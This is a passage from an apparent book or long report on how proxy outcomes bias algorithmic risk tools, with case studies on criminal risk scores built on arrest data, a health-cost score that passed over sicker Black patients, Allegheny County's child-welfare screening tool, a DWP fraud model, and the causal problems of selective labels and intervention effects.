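Comparing raw arrest rates doesn't account for differences in the kinds of assault Black and White offenders committed or where they committed them. Fogliato and colleagues therefore fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic of an incident changes the odds of an arrest with the others held constant. The regressions included the age, sex and race of both parties, whether they knew each other, the time and place, any weapon, the size of the police force and the state.

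On these estimates, being White raised an offender's odds of arrest by about 27% for robbery and by 3% to 4% for assault. The difference was not statistically significant for rape or murder. Earlier studies of the same kind of data had stopped at this point and reported estimates like these as the effect of race.

Fogliato and colleagues then tested whether the regression's estimate for race could be trusted. If the model is correct, that estimate should stay about the same whichever incidents are used to fit it. They repeatedly drew new samples with more of one kind of incident, such as those with young offenders or those with Black victims, and refitted the model. The estimate varied considerably. With White victims, White offenders usually had higher odds of arrest. With Black victims, the difference weakened, and for rape and simple assault it reversed. The difference was strong for middle-aged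 offenders and weak for the young and the old. In assaults, it also weakened or reversed where nearly all the offenders were of one race.

The model was misspecified because it estimated a single effect for race, when the effect differs by kind of incident. An average over all the incidents depends on how many of each kind the dataset contains, so data from 16 other states would probably give a different figure.

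Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger that used similar FBI data. Lantz and Wenger first found that incidents with Black offenders were less likely to end in an arrest. They then looked only at crimes that a Black and a White person had committed together, so that the victim, the place and the police department were the same for both. In those cases, the Black partner was slightly more likely to be arrested. Such pairs are unusual and may not resemble other offenders, but the reversal suggests that the ordinary regressions missed something about the incidents that affects arrest and differs by race.

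### The case for violent arrest

Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded in 2018 that arrests for violence could be a proxy for involvement in violent crime with almost no racial bias. Skeem and Lowenkamp relied on a similar view in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016), when they tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool that federal probation officers use to plan supervision. They compared 33,074 Black and White offenders, matched on age, sex and offence, and gave most weight to arrests for violence as "the most unbiased criterion available".

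Skeem and Lowenkamp had several reasons to think that arrests follow behaviour. Officers have less discretion over violence than over drug use or public disorder. In victim surveys, about 60% of people who have been robbed describe the robber as Black, which is close to the Black share of robbery arrests. When researchers ask people about their own offending, the racial differences resemble those in arrest data, particularly for serious violence. And when a risk factor in the tool changes, such as an offender's drug problem, his likelihood of arrest changes too.

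The victim surveys are the best of this evidence, because the police play no part in them. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) likewise reports strong evidence of large racial differences in serious offending, alongside differences in police contact, and links both to poor and segregated neighbourhoods. Policing alone does not explain the higher rate of violent arrests among Black Americans. The argument from changing risk factors is weaker, because a man who stops using drugs may well commit fewer crimes but also gives officers fewer reasons to search him.

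Victims' descriptions can match the arrest figures even though the FBI data show a gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders, because the surveys include crimes that the police never heard about. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that incidents with Black victims are generally more likely to reach the police. Suppose, with invented reporting rates, that police hear about 48% of violent crimes by Black offenders and 36% of those by White offenders. If police then arrest 42% of the Black offenders they hear about and 56% of the White ones, as in the FBI data, the detection rate is about 20% for both groups.

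Fogliato and colleagues reply that equal averages are not enough. A risk score is supposed to rank individuals, so two people who are equally likely to commit violence should also be equally likely to be arrested for it. Someone who commits a simple assault in Memphis is half as likely to be arrested as he would be in Nashville. A tool trained on arrests from both cities will tend to underestimate reoffending by people whose features are common in Memphis, where most recorded offenders are Black. A tool trained on drug arrests would tend to err the other way. A developer who knows only that arrest data are "biased" and lowers Black defendants' scores to compensate could therefore make a violence score less accurate.

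Arrest records also understate some types of violence more than others. Skeem and Lowenkamp's definition of violence covers homicide, kidnapping, rape, robbery and assault. Police make arrests for about 24% of the rapes they know of and 50% of the assaults, so a man likely to commit rape will look safer than an equally risky man likely to commit assault. Fogliato and colleagues worry that judges would then be more lenient with sex offenders than their real risk justifies. They suggest building separate tools for particular crimes, as developers have already done for partner violence.

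The choice of criterion affected Skeem and Lowenkamp's results. When they counted any arrest, Black and White offenders with the same score were later arrested at almost the same rate. When they counted only arrests for violent offenses, White offenders had a slightly lower rate than Black offenders with the same score, so the tool modestly overestimated White offenders' risk. In the sample, 27% were arrested for an offense of any kind and 7% for a violent one.

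Violent arrest is probably the better of the two measures for comparing Black and White defendants as groups, because it avoids the large disparities in drug enforcement. It has no such advantage for comparing defendants in different cities, and the differences between Memphis and Nashville or Arkansas and Vermont are larger than most of the racial gaps in the table.

### How much of this reaches the scores

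In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the field and found much research on racial differences in how well arrest measures crime, but little that tries to measure how much bias those differences create in risk scores. Most tests for racial bias in the tools treat arrest as an unbiased measure of offending.

The main difficulty is that undetected crimes are not recorded. Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, think it may be impossible to estimate the risk of true offending directly. FBI incident data do not solve the problem because they omit unreported crime and have no code that would let researchers follow an offender across incidents, as studying reoffending requires.

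Zilka and colleagues used surveys to estimate how many offences were missing from the records of people in Harris County, Texas, and added simulated crimes to those records. In four risk assessment tools, the average gap between the scores of Black and White people with similar estimated offending was much larger than the gap between those with similar arrests.

The other way is to ask people what they have done and see whether the tools predict it. An undated talk abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, describes a comparison between conventional models, which are trained on law enforcement data, and models trained on self-reported crime. The conventional models could not reliably separate people whose self-reported risk differed substantially, or group people whose risk was similar. The speaker concludes that, if others replicate the finding, courts and agencies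 should not use conventionally trained tools to judge risks to public safety.

That would be a serious result, but the abstract gives no sample size or measure of accuracy, and it calls self-reports "ground-truth", which overstates their reliability. *Explaining Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Measures* (Krohn, Lizotte and colleagues, 2013) compared what young people at high risk of delinquency said about their arrests with official data, and examined why some reported too few and others too many. If people misreport arrests, which researchers can check, they may well misreport crimes that nobody else knows about. Some of the mismatch could therefore come from the self-reports, but we can't tell how much without figures.

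## Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Health costs are easier to test as a proxy than arrests are. Hospital records of what someone's care cost also contain diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results, so researchers can check how well cost reflects illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did this for one of the most widely used risk scores in American health care. They did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group sells through its Optum division. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

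### The care programme and its target

Hospitals use these scores to fill high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. The hospital in the study automatically identifies patients for enrolment if they score above the 97th percentile. If they score above the 55th, it sends their primary care doctor some background information and asks whether the programme would help them.

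Ideally the hospital would enrol the people who will benefit most. To find them, it would have to know how each patient would do with the programme and without it, but nobody can observe both. Health systems therefore assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict need instead. Need isn't recorded in any file either, so the developers also assume that the people with the greatest needs will cost the most. Cost then stands in for need, and need for benefit, in a chain of proxies like the one Passi and Barocas watched form at the car-loan company.

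Impact Pro's score predicts a patient's total medical spending over the coming year. The inputs come from the previous year's insurance claims and include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers deliberately left out race.

Cost was an ordinary choice of proxy for health needs. Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarizes a person's health care needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Many hospitals' contracts also made them bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care, so future spending mattered to them directly.

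### Equal costs, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of all primary care patients enrolled in such contracts at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, all of whom had insurance. They linked each score to the patient's costs and health in the year the score was meant to predict.

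| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Outpatient visits per year | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits per year | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Average cost, patients at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Average cost, patients in the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Chronic conditions, patients at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

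Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same later health costs, so the score was well calibrated by race for the outcome it predicted. But at the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. At a given score, they also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier medical studies that the difference in blood pressure alone implied 7.6% higher mortality, and the difference in blood sugar 30%.

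Both results can hold because less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The gap is $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 when the comparison holds the specific illnesses constant. As a hypothetical example, suppose each condition adds $2,000 to a White patient's annual costs and $1,500 to a Black patient's. A predicted cost of $6,000 could then belong to a White patient with three conditions or a Black patient with four. The prediction is correct for both, so a more accurate cost model would still give them the same score.

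A simple comparison of overall figures would not have revealed the problem, and might have led a hospital administrator to think the tool favoured Black patients. They cost more than White patients on average because they were much sicker, and they made up 17.7% of patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores but only about 12% of the whole sample.

To estimate the gap's effect on referrals, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a list without it. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working tool would probably not reach that figure, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a tool would have to predict.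 The simulation also only replaced White patients with Black ones, although some White patients below the cut-off were presumably sicker than others above it.

The spending gap has several likely causes, and the data do not separate them. Even with insurance, poorer patients may struggle to get transport, childcare or time off work for an appointment. Relations with doctors matter too. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) adds that costs can also understate need across a whole institution if many of its patients are underinsured. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, so part of the gap might even be unnecessary treatment of White patients, which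 would also make cost a poor guide to need.

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same pattern in a national survey, which makes it less likely that the one hospital's patients were unusual. Among the people with the highest spending, Black respondents had slightly higher costs than White respondents but were considerably sicker. The measures of sickness included emergency visits, nights in hospital and self-rated health, which do not depend on a doctor recording a diagnosis. Among the highest spenders in a second sample, from 2014 and 2015, Black respondents had substantially lower costs than White respondents.

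### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then built three models of their own, using the same patients, features and training method but a different target for each. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest.

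For each model, the table shows what share of all costs and illness in the test data the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
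| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The test data covered roughly 33,000 patient-years, so the top group had about 1,000 places. Black patients got about 140 of those places in the ranking by predicted cost and about 270 in the ranking by predicted conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar across outcomes, which slightly overstates the similarity. The patients chosen by the conditions model had 41% more of the chronic conditions than those chosen by the cost model, which matters if the programme exists to manage those conditions. Still, the racial make-up of the group changed much more, with the Black share nearly doubling.

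The models can perform alike but choose different people because costs and illness are strongly correlated. The sickest patients probably rank near the top on all three targets, and they account for much of each total. The lists differ mainly in who gets the remaining places. Replacing a White patient who has three conditions and sees several specialists with a Black patient who has four and sees none changes the totals only slightly, but it changes who gets a nurse. Black patients were also only about an eighth of the sample, so even large errors about them have a limited effect on the overall average.

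Testing the models' accuracy can't show which outcome the hospital should want, because each model did best on the outcome it had been trained to predict. A developer who measures accuracy by cost, as the Society of Actuaries did, will find that the cost model, which selects the fewest Black patients, is the best of the three. One who measures it by chronic conditions will prefer the model trained to predict them.

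### What the doctors did

Doctors at the hospital helped decide who was enrolled, and they considered every patient who scored above the 55th percentile. They knew things about their patients that were not in the claims data, so in principle they could have noticed that some Black patients were sicker than their scores indicated.

They corrected very little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the people with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Ignoring the original score and enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

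The enrolled patients were no sicker than a random draw of patients with the same scores. They accounted for 3.3% of all chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random draw, and for 2.9% of all costs, compared with 4.4%. The doctors may have chosen patients on other grounds, such as who seemed likely to cooperate with a nurse or benefit from one. The programme's rules also affected the result by excluding people in nursing homes and those whose insurance had lapsed. The simulations could not include these factors, so they don't show that the doctors chose badly. But letting doctors make the final decision did not undo the bias in the scores.

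### Need, diagnosis and benefit

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed and recorded it. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* notes that hospitals use diagnosis codes mainly for billing, so some are wrong. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a review article, says that a recorded diagnosis may reflect the clinician's judgment or the patient's access to care. A count also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure.

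These faults could bias the comparison in either direction. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses, which would make the true gap in health larger than the reported one. Laboratory results do not depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients whose tests were ordered. If doctors tended to test Black patients only once they were visibly ill, the results would make Black patients as a group look sicker than they were. Such errors are unlikely to have produced the same gap in condition counts, blood pressure and several kinds of blood test, and people who rated their own health in the national survey would have had to make a similar error. The finding that cost understates Black patients' illness therefore seems secure, though the exact size of the understatement is less certain.

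*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) compared health costs with health needs in an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which imitates the statistical patterns in the confidential records. The study classified patients as high or low cost and as having many or few health conditions, then counted how often the two classifications did not match. The error rates differed substantially between people in the care programme and people outside it, so an estimate of how badly cost misrepresents need in one group may not apply to the other.

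The assumption that the neediest patients benefit most has had much less scrutiny. In another invented example, one patient has a 60% chance of an emergency admission this year, which the programme would reduce to 55%, perhaps because her illness is too advanced for a nurse to help much. A second patient has a 30% chance, which the programme would reduce to 15% by making sure he takes his medication. A score that predicts need perfectly would rank the first patient higher, but enrolling the second would prevent three times as many admissions on average.

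According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes do not reduce overall spending. They work mainly by preventing sudden crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost might therefore be a better target than total cost or the number of conditions, but a model trained on it would still predict who will have a crisis, not which crises a nurse would prevent. Assigning some programme places at random and comparing the results would be the most direct way to learn which crises are preventable.

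The study therefore gives good evidence that ranking patients by cost passes over sick Black patients, but much weaker evidence about who should have had the places in the programme. The Black share of a corrected list ranges from 21% to 46.5% depending on the method, and none of these figures is an estimate of who would benefit. A hospital that aims to help the sickest patients has reason to reject ranking by cost even without such an estimate. A hospital that mainly wants to save money could defend predicting cost, but it would have to state that aim openly and show that the programme saves money on the people it selects.

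### After the study

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model as it was but changed its target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Part of that improvement was to be expected, since the new target included health and the test measured health. The change required no new statistical method, and the researchers and the company planned to include a better health measure in a later version of the product.

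UnitedHealth publicly defended the original model, telling the Star Tribune that the study had confirmed it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, but the researchers had objected to hospitals using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, asking it to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or stop using it. That December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and the five leading health insurers what they were doing about biased algorithms, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*. In 2020, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, Congress requested a federal review of health care algorithms based on race and ethnicity.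 One such algorithm is a kidney formula that adjusted its results for Black patients. Impact Pro, by contrast, did not use race but discriminated through the outcome it predicted.

The main federal rule that followed also focuses on inputs. It requires hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Impact Pro would presumably fall under this duty, but only because it used age and sex. A cost model with no demographic inputs could pass over the same Black patients without triggering the duty, although the rule's general ban on discrimination through decision tools would still apply.

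Organizations had to comply by May 2025. That month, the American College of Radiology warned that a reorganization of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had left the department's enforcement plans unclear. A court later struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity. HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remained in effect. The list of cancelled provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the duty on decision tools.

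Two other changes in October 2026 apply more directly to scores that predict the wrong outcome. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes how HHS stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers recipients of federal money. A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on paper but harms one group more than another. A clear example is a score that leaves out race but still leads to sick Black patients being passed over.

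The same department also withdrew a disclosure rule. The rule had required makers of certified health record software, since January 2025, to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool in it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included the tool's intended use, the data behind it and how the developer had validated it. A careful buyer could have learned from them that a tool for finding needy patients had been tested only against patients' medical bills. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) ends the requirement from late December and presents the change as a way to reduce the burden on developers and increase competition. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports expected savings of $1.55 billion from the whole package.

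Hospitals can still check a tool's target themselves. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The check can require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, and identified the least biased using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. If a hospital has no better target than cost, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that leaving out some of the features can make the scores fairer and more accurate as a guide to illness. But McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 65% of American hospitals use such tools and that fewer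 than half of those had evaluated them for bias.

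## When earlier decisions shape the recorded outcome

A care management programme affects both how ill its patients become and how much their care later costs. A hospital that trains a new model on those patients' records is partly training it on the effects of its own earlier decisions. Decisions can shape the recorded outcome in three ways. The outcome may be a past decision, as when an employer trains a model on whom it hired, or a university on whom it admitted. A decision may determine whether anyone observes the outcome, as when a judge jails a defendant before trial and no one learns whether he would have attended his hearings. Or a decision may change the outcome, as when a social worker's visits keep a child safe.

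All three affect the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate.

### Removal in place of maltreatment

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener can "screen in" the report, which starts an investigation, or screen it out. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches county records on everyone named in the report, including child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records, and produces a score from 1 to 20. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' account of the second version, explains that each point covers 5% of children's referrals, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% for predicted risk.

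The developers' main concern is serious abuse and neglect, but their model predicts whether a court will order a child removed from home within two years. That outcome is a decision by the same system that uses the score. It misses children whose abuse nobody discovers and includes children whom the county removes needlessly. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that true maltreatment rates are "very difficult, if not impossible, to determine". They also consider it a valid concern that such a model may predict how the system will respond rather than what will happen to the child.

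Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, that Alexandra Chouldechova and others applied to child welfare. The test is to suppose that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what worries remain. A model that perfectly predicted removal would identify every child the county will take from home, including those it should leave there, and would miss every abused child whom nobody finds.

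The first version of the tool included a second model that predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again within two years. The county dropped it, partly because parents in a custody dispute may call repeatedly. A removal is at least harder to bring about than a phone call. Black children were also more overrepresented in referrals than at any later stage, and a model that predicted referrals tended to reproduce this disparity.

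The developers linked the scores to records from the local children's hospital to check whether the scores reflect harm as well as official decisions. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a later hospital visit for children with high-risk referrals to the odds for other children. An odds ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
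|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The scores are associated with injuries, though less strongly for Black children. The developers included cancer as a placebo outcome, since a measure of abuse risk shouldn't predict it, and they found no strong association. That description fits the whole sample, but among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was statistically significant and as large as the one for abusive injury. Cancer is rare, so the estimate is imprecise, but some of the association with injuries may come from something other than abuse, such as how families use the hospital.

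Removals also depend on whom the county investigates. A research summary from the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) describes a before-and-after study by Rittenhouse and colleagues. They estimated that the tool reduced the gap in removal rates between Black and White children in investigated cases from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. The new way of screening calls apparently changed removals, the outcome that the model predicts.

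The same summary describes the target as removal by a judge. On its current web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Unless the target has changed since 2024, this description presents the proxy, removal, as if it were the construct, harm. The display of a similar tool, tested in *Better Together?* (2025), is plainer because it shows workers how often children at each score enter foster care. Call screeners may want to know something other than the likelihood of harm or removal. According to *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), earlier research on the Allegheny tool found that its target did not match the screeners' aims, and that they relied more on their understanding of the family's situation.

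### Refused payments in place of fraud

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also trains a model on past official outcomes. New claimants of Universal Credit can request an advance before their first payment, and the model selects some requests for an official to review. According to the government's public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the output is the probability that a request is fraudulent, but the target comes from "historic Advances outcome data". DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the official then denies payment.

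An official might refuse a claim because the claimant made an honest mistake. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes the model as flagging claims that could contain "fraud and error". If refusals over mistakes count as fraud in the training data, the model learns to flag inaccurate claims as well as dishonest ones. The DWP has withheld its description of the training data, so outsiders can't tell how often mistakes are counted as fraud.

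As a precaution, DWP also sends officials a random sample of requests, without telling them which requests the model selected or how risky it rated them. Their decisions on the random sample show how often they refuse requests that the model had not flagged. By this comparison, the model was about three times as effective as random selection in 2024–25.

### Defendants whom nobody released

A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again only if a judge releases him, and judges try to detain the riskiest people. Courts can hardly release defendants at random to fill in the missing outcomes. Outcomes observed only after one of the possible decisions are called selective labels. The Allegheny developers faced the same problem. They had 82,211 records of children's referrals but trained the second version on only the 45,801 that screeners had screened in, because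 the lack of a removal is weak evidence about a family that nobody investigated.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) estimates what defendants whose outcomes were not recorded would have done, using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The city assigned judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got. The judges saw similar defendants, but some were much more lenient than others.

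Suppose one judge releases 60% of defendants, and 20% of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 80%, and 25% of those released do. Extending a straight line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 30% for all defendants, including those whom real judges detained. Using data on 268 judges, Arnold and colleagues estimated that 34.6% of White defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be arrested again if everyone were released.

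They then trained an algorithm on released defendants, without using race, and set it to recommend release in 73% of cases, as often as the city's judges did. To test whether it treated similar people alike, they needed to know how often it would release defendants who would go on to miss court or face a new arrest. By the same extrapolation, 22.6% of all White defendants and 21.3% of all Black defendants would be released by the algorithm and then miss court or face a new arrest. Dividing these shares by the overall rates of such misconduct (0.226/0.346 and 0.213/0.436) shows that the algorithm would release about 65% of the White defendants who would miss court or face a new arrest, but only 49% of the Black ones. The gap was much smaller among defendants who would do neither. Averaged over all defendants, the algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for White defendants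 than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimated gap by 1.2 points. Selective labels therefore made little difference to this measurement in New York, where judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants. They could matter more where judges detain most people, since the extrapolation from released defendants would have to extend further. Arnold and colleagues write Y* for misconduct but define it as a new arrest or a missed hearing, so their method does not correct for offences that police never record.

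### Help that hides the risk

In child welfare and medicine, the agency often sees an outcome for everyone but has already changed it for some. Let T = 1 if a family received an intervention and T = 0 if it did not. Y(0) is the outcome the family would have without the intervention, whatever actually happened. An agency deciding whom to help wants E[Y(0) | X], the average of that outcome among families with features X. For a yes-or-no outcome such as harm, this is simply the probability of harm without help. A model trained on all past cases estimates E[Y | X] instead, which mixes treated and untreated families:

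E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 0]

Suppose that 60% of high-need cases end in harm without intervention and 15% with it, and that the agency intervenes in 80% of them. The recorded harm rate for high-need cases is then 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 60% = 24%. Suppose also that a second group has less need and receives no help, and that 30% of its cases end in harm.

| Group | Harm without help | Harm with help | Share helped | Recorded harm |
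|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need | 60% | 15% | 80% | 24% |
| Moderate need | 30% | not known | 0% | 30% |

The model will rank the moderate-need group as riskier. If the agency has 100 families in each group but can help only 100, following this ranking leaves the high-need families without help, and 60 of them come to harm. Helping the high-need families instead would mean 15 cases of harm among them and 30 in the moderate-need group, or 45 in total. Better services make the mistake worse because they make the high-need group look safer. If help reduced harm to 5% among the high-need families who received it, the group's recorded harm would fall to 16%.

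Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect, one form of decision dependency. They cite work by Amanda Coston and others showing that models trained on recorded outcomes systematically underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to help. E[Y | X] is still the right quantity for some purposes, such as when a manager expects staff to keep making decisions as before and wants to know how many cases of harm to plan for.

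### Where the errors enter

Guerdan and colleagues draw the relationships in a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows run from the recorded features X and unrecorded information Z, such as what a caller said on the phone, to the decision D. X and Z are also connected to the construct Y* and the proxy Y. When the decision can affect what happens next, arrows also run from D to Y* and Y. They use the diagram to identify five sources of error in a target, shown here with examples from child welfare.

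| Source of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Y differs systematically from Y* | Nobody discovers the abuse, so no court orders a removal |
| Intervention effects | D changes Y and Y* | Services make the home safer |
| Selective labels | Y is visible only after one decision | Investigators see only screened-in families |
| Selection bias | X or Z influenced past decisions | Screeners investigated parents with jail records more often |
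| Confounding | Z influenced both D and the outcome | A caller's account alarms the screener and reflects real danger |

When the decision can't affect the outcome, as when a model estimates the nutritional content of food, only measurement error arises. Guerdan and colleagues point out that researchers often use tasks of this kind to study how people use predictions, while agencies mostly use predictions to choose actions meant to change the outcome.

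The decision a prediction should assume depends on what the agency is offering. A county offering help needs to estimate the risk without that help. A judge considering release needs to estimate the risk if the defendant goes free, and a bank the risk of default if it makes the loan.

### Learning from untreated cases

The simplest way to estimate E[Y(0) | X] is to train only on people who did not receive the intervention. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, set out the conditions under which this works. An untreated family's recorded outcome must be the one it would have without treatment, so that Y = Y(0) (consistency), and treating one family must not affect another's outcome (no interference). Among families with the same recorded features, the decision to intervene must be unrelated to what would have happened without it (conditional ignorability). And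 some families of every kind that the model will score must have gone untreated (overlap). Then

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality follows from conditional ignorability and the second from consistency. In the example, 60% of the untreated high-need cases show harm, which is the correct rate.

A model can also use everyone's features but give treated cases a weight of zero and each untreated case a weight of 1 / P(T = 0 | X). If 20 of 100 high-need families went untreated and 12 of those came to harm, each untreated family counts five times, and the estimated rate of harm is again 60 in 100.

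Conditional ignorability is the hardest condition to believe, because a good call screener uses information that the database lacks. Suppose 100 high-need families look identical on paper, but the screeners hear something alarming about 80 of them and intervene. Without intervention, 65% of those 80 families would have come to harm, compared with 40% of the other 20. The average risk across all 100 is therefore 60%, but a model trained on the 20 untreated families will estimate it at 40%. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, since they would also omit what the screeners heard.

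Allegheny's rules affect the overlap condition. A report that scores 18 or more and involves a child under 16 is now screened in by default. If staff always followed the default, there would be no untreated cases at the top of the scale. In an early study, supervisors overrode about a quarter of these mandatory screen-ins, so some untreated cases remain. But the supervisors presumably had reasons for their overrides, and if those reasons are not in the records, the untreated families differ from the rest in ways the data don't show.

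The county's choice of target also moved the tool away from estimating the risk without intervention. The first version's removal model estimated the risk of placement outside the home "if the referral is screened-in", according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). The re-referral model learned from screened-out children, so it came closer to estimating what would happen if the county did nothing, but re-referral was a poor proxy for harm. When the county kept only the removal model, the remaining outcome was more closely tied to serious harm, but the model predicted what would happen after an investigation. A family that would do well once an investigator arranged help could therefore get a low score, even though it would benefit from being investigated.

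### Scores that fulfil themselves

Just as effective help makes people at high risk look safe, harmful punishment can make people look dangerous. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record whom police arrest on a drug charge. A tool rates him as high risk, so the judge gives him the maximum sentence of five years. In prison, a cellmate extorts money from him and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man who is said to owe the gang money. The tool's prediction came true only because the judge acted on its score.

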